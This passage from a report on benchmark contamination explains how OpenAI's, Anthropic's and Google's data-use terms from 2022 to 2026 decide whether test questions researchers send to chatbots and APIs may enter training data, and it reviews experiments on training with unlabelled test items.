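The survey's figures stop in early October 2023. Balloccu and colleagues set up a website where other researchers could report further leaks, but the published total does not include later reports. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey for 2024 to 2026.

Some researchers did adopt the survey's distinction between the website and the API. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* cites the survey and applies the same rule to its own experiments. Others have continued to test models on consumer websites, sometimes for good reasons. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 medical cases through their consumer websites to see how they would perform for a clinician who used them directly. An API test would not have reproduced those conditions.

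*Authors’ Reply* concerns a study that compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek on unpublished multiple-choice questions about orthopaedics. Critics asked whether the models might have seen the questions before. The researchers replied that the questions came from private exams and were therefore unlikely to appear in public sources. This is a reasonable defence of the scores in their study, although the exams had been in use for more than five years. But the researchers entered the questions through the web interfaces, so the defence would be weaker for a later model, unless they had opted out of training or the terms ruled it out.

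A new survey would need to know how each group accessed the model. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of papers that use language models to find and screen scientific literature, reports that most of them used commercial models through an API. The access route was clear in nearly all the papers on screening but often unclear in those on finding literature, many of which would be impossible to classify under the 2023 rule. There are also more models now. Balloccu and colleagues could work from a single company's policy, but a new survey would have to match each conversation with the provider's terms on that date.

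They had also planned to use OpenAI's API to measure how the leaked test data affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but no results seem to have appeared. Simply comparing scores on datasets in the high and low classes could easily mislead. Researchers tend to send small datasets in full and take samples from large ones, so the two classes differ in size and probably in difficulty and fame too.

The 57 entries in the two moderate classes would be more useful, because researchers had sent some items from each entry and apparently left others out. If they had chosen their samples at random and published them, a later model could be tested on both groups, much as in the split test for the stance tweets. The comparison would work only if few other people had sent the remaining items, which can't be confirmed from the survey.

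## OpenAI's rules on training with conversations, 2022 to 2026

Whether a researcher exposed a test item to OpenAI depends on the company's terms on the day of the test. Before 1 March 2023, OpenAI could train on both website chats and API data. For most of 2023, its terms allowed training on website chats but not on API data, and Balloccu and colleagues could rely on that distinction. In later years, the distinction is no longer enough to tell whether an item was exposed, because ChatGPT users can now withhold their chats, and OpenAI offers some API customers free usage if they share their data.

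### Before March 2023

In January 2023, OpenAI answered "Yes" to the question "Will you use my conversations for training?" in ChatGPT's FAQ (quoted in Penn, 2023, *You Ask, I Answer*), and added that its trainers might review conversations to improve its systems. By 2026, OpenAI's answer to the same question, in *What is ChatGPT*, was that it may train on what users enter and that they can opt out.

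The API gave researchers little more protection at the time. OpenAI's *API data usage policies* (2023) states that the company may have used data sent before 1 March for improvements, unless the customer had opted out. This applies to tests of GPT-3 and related models, because ChatGPT had no public API before that date. OpenAI did train on some API prompts, including the sample used for early ChatGPT that Aiyappa and colleagues describe.

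Opting out could be slow. In *How to opt-out of data for GPT3*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer said they had emailed the support team, as a help article instructed, and heard nothing for three weeks. OpenAI had meanwhile added to the article a form whose title mentioned only DALL-E (the company's image generator) and ChatGPT, not the API. *User Content Opt Out Request* (Synder, 2024) reproduces a form with the same scope. This is only one customer's account, but it suggests that a researcher who asked to opt out in February 2023 could not assume that OpenAI had acted on the request by the time of the test.

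### The API change of 1 March 2023

OpenAI released the model behind ChatGPT through its API on 1 March 2023 and changed its rules on API data the same day. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, it would no longer use API data to train models or otherwise improve its services unless the customer's organisation opted in, and it would keep the data for only 30 days by default. *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* presents the change as a response to complaints from developers and users.

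Two weeks later, OpenAI (2023) added the distinction to its Terms of Use. The 14 March version separates "API Content", which the company does not use to develop or improve its services, from "Non-API Content", which it may use. The definitions depend on which service handles the message, so questions that researchers sent through unofficial wrappers seem to count as Non-API Content.

In its new policy, OpenAI promised not to train on data that customers submit through the API, but it did not specify whether this covered prompts from before 1 March. Those prompts could already have gone into training, as Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* also notes, and the policy did not clearly rule out using them later.

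OpenAI may also have stopped training on API data before it changed the rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company had not trained on any API data "for a while", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*. He gave no date in that remark. If OpenAI had stopped by January, test items that researchers sent through the API in February would not have contaminated a later model, though they were still exposed because the terms allowed training.

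### Separate controls for history and training

On 25 April 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a simpler way to opt out of training by adding a control to the account settings, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) reported that day. The control turned off chat history and training together. OpenAI promised in *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* not to train on conversations started with history off. It would keep them for 30 days, review them only if it needed to check for abuse, and then delete them. An opt-out form already existed, and Proskauer's *OpenAI Eases Procedure to Opt Out of Inputs Being Used for Training* mentions that the law firm had earlier recommended it to companies worried about confidentiality.

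This arrangement was awkward for researchers because the chat history was a convenient record of the test, and without it they had to save every reply themselves. A privacy portal on OpenAI's website let users keep their history and still opt out of training, but according to Beebom, a technology news site, OpenAI did not promote the portal anywhere in ChatGPT's interface.

OpenAI separated the two settings about a year later. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* (1 May 2024) reported a new switch called "Improve the model for everyone", available to free and paying users. Turning it off stopped training on new chats but left the chat history in place.

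For a test between April 2023 and May 2024, evidence that chat history was off is also evidence that the researcher had opted out of training. Saved chats from that period suggest that training was on, but the researcher might have opted out through the portal. For tests run since the new switch arrived, saved chats are not evidence of the training setting either way.

### The rules in late 2026

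OpenAI still turns training on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, so paying for Plus or Pro does not by itself keep test items out of training. A signed-in user's choice applies to the account on both the web and mobile apps, while a signed-out user's choice applies only in that browser. If a researcher turned training off in her account and later tested the model signed out in another browser, training would be on by default.

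According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, an opt-out covers only new conversations. A researcher who enters her questions on Monday and opts out on Tuesday has already exposed them. It is less clear whether the opt-out covers questions she later adds to Monday's chat. The safest course is to turn training off before starting a new chat.

If a user who has opted out of training clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A tester might easily overlook this and click thumbs-down on a wrong answer. A version of the same article dated 13 March 2026 did not include this exception for ChatGPT users who had opted out. The omission doesn't prove that the rule was new, because OpenAI may have stated it elsewhere, but it is a reason to check the terms that applied on the date of a test.

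OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, which stay out of the user's history. But if a user saves one, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's training setting. A researcher who left training on and saved a temporary chat as a record of her test would therefore expose the questions in it.

ChatGPT's main training switch also covers tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A separate setting, "Include environments", determines whether OpenAI may also train on additional context from the environments in which Codex works, and neither the main switch nor the privacy portal changes it. If a researcher runs a coding benchmark in an environment that contains the automatic checks or a reference solution, allowing training on that environment could give OpenAI much more than the question.

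Voice mode also has its own control. OpenAI also runs "Trusted Access" programmes, such as Daybreak, for people who do more sensitive work with its models. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, the company may use the content to improve its models even if the user has turned training off. It says it does this to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. A researcher running a cybersecurity benchmark in such a session could not rely on the ordinary switch to keep the questions out of training.

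OpenAI doesn't train by default on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or from the API. It has separated business from personal services since 2023, when its *Business terms* (2023) placed ChatGPT Enterprise and the API under a different contract from personal accounts. A university researcher could therefore use the ordinary chat interface through an Edu workspace without exposing her questions, unless the university had agreed to share its data. For a test from 2026, the statement "We used ChatGPT" is not enough to determine whether the questions were exposed.

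### Free API usage in exchange for data

API customers can let OpenAI use their data, and the company offers some of them a financial incentive to do so. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, sharing is off by default, and an owner of the organisation's account can turn it on for all projects or selected ones. OpenAI says it will use the shared data to identify usage patterns, measure the quality of its models and inform future evaluation and training.

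Eligible organisations receive free tokens every day for prompts and replies they share with OpenAI. The allowance depends on the model and the organisation's usage tier.

| Models | Free tokens a day, tiers 1–2 | Free tokens a day, tiers 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | 250,000 | 1 million |
| Smaller models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | 2.5 million | 10 million |

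This allowance is enough for a substantial evaluation. If a question and its reply together take 500 tokens, an organisation in the higher tiers could test 2,000 questions a day for free on a larger model, or 20,000 on a smaller one. Models that reason at length before answering would use up the allowance much sooner. OpenAI's list of eligible models includes none from the GPT-6 series.

Under a separate offer, OpenAI processes up to seven evaluation runs a week for free if customers use its own evaluation tool and share the data. This could expose more than ordinary prompts do, because evaluations often include the reference answers used for scoring. When they do, the researcher would be giving OpenAI both the questions and the answers, with permission to train on them.

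In the Playground, a web page where developers try out API models, a user who clicks thumbs-down can also choose to share the conversation up to that point, if the owner has enabled feedback. OpenAI leaves feedback off by default here as well.

The person running a test may not know whether data sharing is on. Only owners can see or change the setting, so a doctoral student using a laboratory's account would have to ask. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* concluded that its API tests could not put test items into later training data, but this is true only if the researchers' organisation had not opted in. OpenAI also requires customers to have permission for what they share and asks them not to include confidential or proprietary material. A laboratory that accepted free tokens in return for sharing data while testing someone else's private benchmark could therefore break the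 terms and expose the questions.

### How long OpenAI keeps conversations

How long OpenAI keeps a chat does not determine whether it may train on it. A regular chat can stay in a user's history for years without OpenAI having permission to train on it, if the user has turned training off. When training is on, OpenAI could use even a chat that the user deletes the next day, as long as it does so before the deletion.

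When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep the conversation for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. De-identification removes details that could reveal who someone is. This does little to protect a benchmark, because a question about drug interactions or calculus usually contains no personal information and would be left unchanged.

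OpenAI keeps the API logs it uses to monitor abuse for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Some API features store data separately. For example, OpenAI keeps conversations created with its Conversations feature and data in its evaluation tool until the customer deletes them. Approved customers can use Zero Data Retention, which keeps prompts and replies out of the abuse logs. Even then, some features still store data, and OpenAI may keep images that it suspects show child sexual abuse.

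The next table combines the training and retention rules for late 2026. The retention periods for Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces come from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), where the Business plan appears under its earlier name, Team.

| Route | May OpenAI train by default? | How the customer can change this | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro, regular chat | Yes | Turn off the training switch or use the privacy portal, for new conversations only | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
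| Temporary Chat | No | Saving the chat brings it under the account's setting | Up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business | No | The organisation can opt in | Users decide; deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | No | The organisation can opt in | Administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| API, standard settings | No | An owner can opt in | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; some stored data until deleted |
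| API, data sharing on | Yes | An owner can turn sharing off | No separate period given for shared data |
| API, Zero Data Retention | No | The customer cannot opt in to sharing | No prompts or replies in abuse logs; some features still store data |

### The 2025 preservation order

A court suspended some of these deletion periods for part of 2025. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over the use of their articles to train its models. In May 2025, the federal court in Manhattan issued a preservation order requiring OpenAI to keep possible evidence, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

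The order required OpenAI to keep and separate all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted and API data that would normally have expired after 30 days. The order's wording also covered temporary chats. The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to the API, but not to Enterprise, Edu or API customers with Zero Data Retention.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data lasted about four months. The two sides agreed to end it as of 26 September 2025 in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web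 domains the publishers had named. The agreement set no date for deleting the older logs.

In an October 2025 update, OpenAI described the remaining material as a limited set of user data from April to September of that year. The order came in May, but chats deleted in April might still have been awaiting removal then, which would explain the earlier start date.

The order required OpenAI to keep the conversations as evidence. It did not give the company permission to train on them, and it did not change users' settings or the company's promises to API customers. OpenAI said that it stored the conversations separately, that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that it could use them only to meet its legal obligations. The court's document confirms that OpenAI had created separate data tables for these logs but does not show who had access to them.

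Some people suspected that OpenAI welcomed the order as an excuse to keep more data. The software developer Simon Willison called such arguments bad faith and pointed out that OpenAI was fighting the order. He thought this counted against the belief that the company trains on everything users send. It is only weak evidence about OpenAI's training practices, because the company also had commercial reasons to object, such as the risk of losing API customers to a provider that could still promise to delete their data.

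For a benchmark, the order mainly affected how long OpenAI kept copies of the questions. Suppose a researcher in Chicago tested ChatGPT in July 2025 with training on her chats turned off, then deleted them. OpenAI would have kept a copy because of the order, but she would not have exposed the questions, because the terms did not allow training on them. If training had been on, she would have exposed the questions as soon as she sent them, with or without the order.

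In the same lawsuit, the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers access to 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI confirms in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied after appealing to the district judge. The company says its access controls prevent the Times from copying material that is not directly relevant to the case. The publishers' side could have read any benchmark questions in those conversations, but this would not have put the questions into a model's training data.

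### Three invented papers

In the first invented paper, a chemist types 400 unpublished questions into ChatGPT in January 2023. She sends no answers and never asks to opt out. All 400 count as exposed because OpenAI said at the time that it used conversations for training. Turning on the new privacy control in April would not have changed the status of her January chats. Readers can't tell from the paper whether OpenAI selected any of the questions or whether one of its trainers read them.

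In another paper, a team tests a GPT-3 model through the API at a rate of 100 questions a day, from 20 February to 3 March 2023. The paper, published in June, says "We used the API, so OpenAI does not train on our data." That was true in June but not during most of the experiment. The team sent 900 of its 1,200 questions before the rules changed, and those count as exposed unless it had opted out. The other 300 count as exposed only if it opted in to sharing. A reader would need the dates of the queries to sort the questions correctly, because the publication date is misleading here.

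In the last paper, a physicist tests ChatGPT Plus in late 2026. He turns training off before he begins, then enters 200 questions in eight regular chats of 25 each. He clicks the thumbs-down button whenever the model makes a mistake that surprises him, which happens once in each of three chats.

He rated only three replies, but OpenAI may train on the whole of each conversation, so he has exposed 75 questions. His opt-out still covers the other 125. The same three ratings would have exposed only three questions if he had started a new chat for each question, whereas a single rating would have exposed all 200 if he had asked them in one chat. If he had also typed the correct answer after each surprising mistake, he would have exposed the answers to three of the questions as well.

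He could truthfully write in his paper that he had opted out of training, and readers would have no reason to suspect that more than a third of his questions had been exposed. If he noticed the problem later, he could delete the three chats, and OpenAI would normally remove them within 30 days, except for any copies it had already de-identified and separated from his account.

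## Anthropic's 2025 change of terms and Google's unpaid API

The 2023 survey of ChatGPT papers counted tests through the website as exposed and tests through the API as safe, which matched OpenAI's terms for most of that year. The same rule would have been wrong for both Anthropic and Google in April 2024. Anthropic did not normally train on chats in its consumer service, claude.ai, while Google's terms let it use whatever developers sent through its Gemini API. Both companies have since changed their terms. Exposure now depends mainly on the account's settings at Anthropic, and on billing and location for Google's API.

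### Claude chats before August 2025

Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from 19 February 2025, the company could train on users' prompts and Claude's replies only if it had flagged the conversation for safety review, the user had reported it (by sending feedback, for instance), or the user had explicitly opted in. An older version of the policy has nearly the same clause. According to heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025), Anthropic had until then differed from its competitors in not training on chats.

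A researcher could trigger the feedback exception by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single reply. Anthropic then stored the entire conversation, separated it from her user ID and could train on it. In mid-2024, Anthropic kept such feedback for ten years.

The safety exception matters for benchmarks about dangerous subjects because questions about pathogens or computer intrusion may trigger a provider's filters even when the person asking only wants to score the answers. Anthropic could use flagged conversations to train models for its Trust and Safety team, including generative models and classifiers. This use is narrower than training the next public version of Claude, so its effect on a later benchmark score is less certain. In most other tests from this period, researchers who sent no feedback and had not opted in did not expose their questions.

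### The choice users had to make

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) announced that the company would train on consumer chats and coding sessions if users allowed it. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, and to Claude Code, the company's coding tool, when used from those accounts. Paying for Pro or Max therefore did not by itself keep test items out of training.

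New users chose at sign-up whether Anthropic could train on their chats, and existing users chose through a pop-up window. Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* described a large "Accept" button, a smaller training switch already set to "On", and a "Not now" option. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* also reported that Anthropic had turned the setting on by default. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch allowed the training.

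Anthropic describes its 2025 change of terms as users choosing to allow training, whereas Open Terms Archive called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. The second description is more useful for judging whether benchmark questions were exposed, because a researcher who didn't think about the setting would probably have left it on.

Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September 2025 to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October, according to the revision log in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. For anyone who accepted earlier, the new terms took effect immediately. A researcher who tested Claude on 15 September after accepting in August with the switch on would have exposed her questions, while one who tested it the same day after clicking "Not now" would still have been under the old terms. For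 tests from those weeks, a reader would need to know both when the researcher accepted and when she ran the test.

### A 2024 test reopened after the change

Anthropic applied the new rules only to "new or resumed" chats and coding sessions. A researcher's old test conversation was therefore not covered unless the researcher continued it, but a single follow-up message could expose the whole conversation.

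Suppose a linguist enters 60 unpublished questions into a single claude.ai chat in May 2024. She rates no replies, Anthropic flags nothing, and she never opts in to training. Her questions are not exposed, and she can correctly write in her paper that Anthropic's terms did not allow training on them. When she clicks "Accept" in September 2025 and leaves the training switch on, the old chat is still unaffected.

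In November 2025, a colleague asks why Claude got question 12 wrong. The linguist finds the old chat and types "Explain your answer to question 12", which resumes the conversation under the new terms. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the data the company may use to improve its models includes "the entire related conversation". On the natural reading, that one message exposes all 60 questions, 18 months after the test. If she had also pasted in the answer key in 2024 so that Claude could grade itself, the message would expose the reference answers too.

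Her published statement was true when she wrote it, but a reader could not tell from the paper that the situation had since changed. The linguist could have avoided this by copying question 12 into an Incognito chat, because Anthropic does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the training setting is on. It's less clear whether opening an old chat only to read it would count as resuming it.

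Anthropic excludes raw content from connectors, which let Claude read from services such as Google Drive, from its training data, but may include anything the user copies directly into the conversation. A researcher who keeps her test in a Drive file and lets Claude read it there gains some protection for the file. But if Claude repeats each question before answering, the questions become part of the conversation.

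### Opting out later and deleting the chat

The linguist can still limit the use of her questions. If she turns off the training setting, Anthropic will stop using both her stored and new chats in future training, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. She can also leave the setting on for other work and delete only the chat that contains her questions, since Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted chats.

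Neither step removes her questions from models that Anthropic has already trained or from training that has already started. If a training run that included her chat began in December 2025, deleting the chat in January 2026 would not remove it from that run.

The training choice also affects how long Anthropic keeps the data. If a user allows training, Anthropic can keep de-identified data in its training pipelines for up to five years, according to *How long do you store my data?* Heise online reported that the company justified this period by the time it takes to develop a model, and that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. If the linguist neither deleted her November 2025 chat nor changed the setting, it could therefore stay available until November 2030, long enough for several generations of models.

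According to Anthropic's announcement, users who do not allow training stay on the existing 30-day retention period. According to the storage article, this means Anthropic removes a chat from its back-end systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. A chat that the user leaves in her history can last longer.

Anthropic keeps feedback for five years, down from ten in 2024, and may keep safety-flagged prompts and replies for up to two years. Even when users have opted out of training, it may train on conversations they rate and use flagged ones to improve its safety systems.

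### Work accounts and the Claude API

The August 2025 change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API. Anthropic tells commercial customers, in their version of *Is my data used for model training?*, that by default it will not train on their prompts or Claude's replies. A student who tests Claude through her university's plan therefore does not expose her questions by default, and the same is true of ChatGPT's Edu workspaces.

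The feedback exception applies to commercial customers too. If a member of a laboratory's Team account clicks thumbs-down on a wrong answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can prevent this by turning off the "Rate chats" setting, which removes the option to send feedback.

Anthropic revised its consumer privacy policy again in January and July 2026 but did not change the basic rule on training. In a side-by-side comparison by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, both versions use nearly identical sentences to allow training unless the user opts out. The July revision mainly added details about connected apps, identity checks and research studies. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026) records an editorial change on 9 July and another revision, with 11 new sentences, on 12 September.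 A researcher who tested Claude after 12 September should save a copy of the policy as it stood on the day of the test.

### How the unpaid Gemini API became a separate case

Google's developer terms cover the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, a website where developers can try the models. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* of 20 March 2024 did not distinguish between paid and unpaid use. Google could use any submitted content to develop its products and machine learning technologies, and human reviewers could read and annotate prompts and replies. Researchers who ran a benchmark through the API that April therefore exposed every question they sent, even if they believed that APIs were safe.

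Google first distinguished paid from unpaid services in the terms effective 14 May 2024. It promised not to use prompts or replies from paid services to improve its products, but kept its earlier rights for unpaid services. The same offering could be either, depending on whether Google charged the customer for it. A customer who paid for the API but ran a test in AI Studio, which was free, was therefore still using an unpaid service.

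Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), effective 20 May 2025, the paid data rules cover all of a customer's use of the Gemini API and AI Studio once the customer activates a Cloud Billing account, even if that use is free. The researcher's free AI Studio session would therefore have exposed her questions in June 2024 but not in June 2025.

Both the 2024 and 2025 versions make an exception for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, applying the paid data rules even to their free use of these developer services.

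These distinctions still held in the summer of 2026. In June, Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced a billing page on which Google invited developers to link a billing account to keep their prompts from being used to improve its products. In August, the "Used to improve our products" row of Google's price list read "Yes" for the free tier and "No" for the paid one. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* (2026) classed the changes it detected in June and August as product notices that did not change data handling.

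Google states in its documentation for *Gemini CLI*, a tool for using Gemini from a command line, that data from unpaid API use may improve its products, "including for model training". This is more explicit than a reference to product improvement alone, which could mean many things besides training.

### Three ways to test Gemini

The consumer Gemini app has separate rules, where a setting called "Keep Activity" controls both saved history and training. When it is on, Google may train its models on the user's chats, with help from human reviewers, according to the privacy notice that ConductAtlas quotes. When it is off, Google does not train on future chats unless the user sends feedback. OpenAI similarly linked history and training in ChatGPT from April 2023 until about May 2024.

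Even with the setting off, Google keeps chats for up to 72 hours to provide the service and process feedback. With the setting on, it deletes activity after 18 months by default (Google, *Gemini*), and users can choose a shorter or longer period. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google (2025) stored it separately from the account for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity. Terms.Law (2026) reported the same periods in June 2026.

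| | Gemini app | Unpaid Gemini API and AI Studio | Paid Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training allowed by default? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the user can change this | Turn off Keep Activity | Activate a billing account | The owner can choose to share logs |
| Human review | Some chats | Possible, for quality and product improvement | Possible when monitoring for abuse |
| Retention | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to three years for reviewed chats | No general period in the 2025 terms | Abuse logs for a "limited period" |
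| Exception for the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Not covered by the developer terms | Google applies the paid data rules | No difference |

The European exception is part of the developer terms and does not cover the Gemini app. A researcher in Zurich who switches from the free API to the app therefore has to check her Keep Activity setting.

Before reviewers see data from unpaid API use, Google disconnects it from the user's account, API key and project. The terms permit reviewers to annotate the data but don't specify what reviewers write, so they might add correct answers, as OpenAI's annotators might have done for early ChatGPT.

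Google tells users not to submit confidential information to its unpaid services, which rules out submitting another group's private benchmark. OpenAI gives the same instruction for shared API data.

According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, logs from billed projects are private to the project, but the owner can choose to share them as feedback to help improve Google's models. Logging is already on by default for calls to the Interactions API, and will be for another type of API call in projects created from 26 October 2026. Logging alone does not expose test items, but it creates a file of questions and replies that the owner could later share.

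### Why "we used the API" is not enough

Suppose that in September 2026, three researchers run the same script, which sends 1,000 questions to a Gemini model through the API. Two work in Boston, one without a billing account and one with billing activated. The third works in Zurich without a billing account. None of them shares logs with Google.

Under the terms above, only the first researcher exposes the 1,000 questions. All three could write "We used the Gemini API" in their papers, and their code and prompts could be identical. To tell them apart, a reader would have to know each account's billing status and location. If the two Boston researchers had run the test in early April 2024, both would have exposed their questions.

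Testing through an API that exposes the questions may also give the provider more data than testing in a chat window, because a script can send an entire benchmark in a clean, consistent format. Rate limits on Google's free tier slow this down, but a researcher can spread a large test over many days.

Anthropic's exemption for API use also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, two cloud services that offer models from several developers. The cloud company may still keep the prompts temporarily. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google Cloud gives a retention period of up to 30 days, while Anthropic's commercial terms govern their use. If a paper reports testing Claude "through Google", its prompts would therefore fall under different rules from prompts sent to Gemini on Google's free tier.

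Model-routing services, which pass prompts to models from many developers, add another company that could store or reuse the questions. The router's terms and the receiving provider's terms both matter, and a free endpoint may have different data rules from a paid one for the same model. Other developers whose models researchers often test, such as DeepSeek and xAI, have their own rules, separate from those of Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek releases the weights of many of its models, so a researcher with enough computing power can run one on hardware she controls without sending the questions to any provider.

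## Experiments on training with test questions that lack answers

Even if a provider's terms allow it to train on a test question, doing so may not raise the model's later score. If the prompt included the correct answer, the model could learn it. But most exposed questions probably came without answers. Among the 90 papers that used the ChatGPT website, Balloccu and colleagues mention only "several" whose prompts included them. For questions without answers, the correct answer would have to come from somewhere else, such as an annotator or the model's own replies.

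### How OpenAI used logged prompts for InstructGPT

OpenAI has described in detail one way of training on users' prompts. It made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions, using annotations from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) divides the tuning into three stages, each with its own set of prompts.

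Suppose one of the prompts came from the pharmacologist's exam and asked which of four antibiotics most raises the level of the cholesterol drug simvastatin: clarithromycin, azithromycin, amoxicillin or doxycycline. The correct answer is clarithromycin, but she didn't send it, and the model chose azithromycin.

In the first stage, OpenAI trained the model for 16 passes on replies that the annotators wrote to about 13,000 prompts. If an annotator wrote "clarithromycin", the model would be trained on the question with its correct answer 16 times, just as if the pharmacologist had sent a labelled item. But the annotator might not know the answer. OpenAI's screening test focused on sensitivity to different groups' preferences and on recognising harmful content, and Ouyang and colleagues do not mention a test of specialist knowledge.

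In the second stage, annotators ranked four to nine machine-written replies to each of 33,000 training prompts to train the reward model, which scores replies. This stage could teach the model the answer "clarithromycin" without anyone writing the word, but only if at least one reply contained it and the annotator preferred that reply. Annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the rankings could easily have rewarded a fluent wrong answer.

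The third stage used 31,000 prompts from the API and no human labels. The model wrote a reply to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. Training could reinforce a correct answer to the simvastatin question only if the model produced that answer and the reward model scored it highly, perhaps because of rankings from the second stage.

OpenAI also filtered the prompts, which it took from the Playground. It used no more than 200 from any one user, so a single account could have contributed fewer than a quarter of the 860 tweets in the stance dispute. It also removed prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. If the pharmacologist had pasted the same long instructions before every question, the filter might have discarded most of her exam as duplicates.

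This procedure dates from before ChatGPT, and OpenAI may have changed it since. In *It’s infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, Willison (2023) called the InstructGPT work the best clue he had seen to how OpenAI used conversations. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", which could describe many procedures. Willison concluded that outsiders could only guess how OpenAI used the conversations.

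### Continued pretraining on conversations

Balloccu and colleagues guessed that the training method was continued pretraining. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Continued pretraining repeats this on a smaller collection of text, usually from one field.

If the provider trained the model on only the pharmacologist's message, the model would learn to predict the words of her question. The message names all four antibiotics but doesn't mark clarithromycin as correct. The training might make the model more familiar with the subject and format, but the answer would have to come from earlier training or another source.

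If the provider used the whole conversation, the model would also be trained to predict the earlier model's reply and could learn any mistake in it. The conversation would contain the correct answer only if the earlier model had answered correctly or the pharmacologist had corrected it later in the chat.

Balloccu and colleagues cite *Don't Stop Pretraining?* (Shi and Lipani, 2023) to support their view that unlabelled questions can still help a model. Shi and Lipani used RoBERTa, a small language model that learns by filling in missing words. In their main experiments with few labels, they began with 16 labelled examples per class for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They trained one copy of the model on these examples and used it to label the rest of the training texts. They then added a prompt template and a label to each text, continued pretraining a second copy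 on the result, and tuned that copy on the original labelled examples.

This raised scores by an average of 6.8 points across 16 tasks. Continued pretraining on the texts alone, without templates or labels, lowered scores on 12 of the 16.

Balloccu and colleagues summarise Shi and Lipani's study as showing that text with instructions improves performance even if the model does not see the gold (human-made) labels. But most of the texts had machine-made labels instead. Shi and Lipani also tested templates and labels separately on eight tasks. The average score was 72.2 without continued pretraining, 77.5 with templates and labels, 73.5 with labels only and 72.2 with templates only. The template-only version is closest to a test question sent with instructions but no answer. It did not raise the average score, although scores rose on five of the eight tasks.

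A saved conversation also contains the chatbot's reply, which could serve as a machine-made label. If a provider trained on both the question and the reply, its data would be closer to what Shi and Lipani's full method uses. Accurate labels mattered in their experiments. Random labels improved the score in 19 of 32 comparisons, but labels from the trained model worked consistently better.

Shi and Lipani took the extra training text from their datasets' training portions and measured scores on separate test portions. The gains in score therefore came from getting better at the task, and don't show what happens when a model trains on the test questions themselves.

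### Questions alone compared with questions and answers

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, pretrained several versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They added no test items to the training data for one version. For another, they added the text of every test item once. For a third, they added the text followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. They trained each version three times and averaged the scores.

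| Test | Nothing added | Text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews (accuracy, %) | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage (F1) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN and Daily Mail, news summaries (ROUGE-1) | 24.76 | 26.84 | 28.80 |

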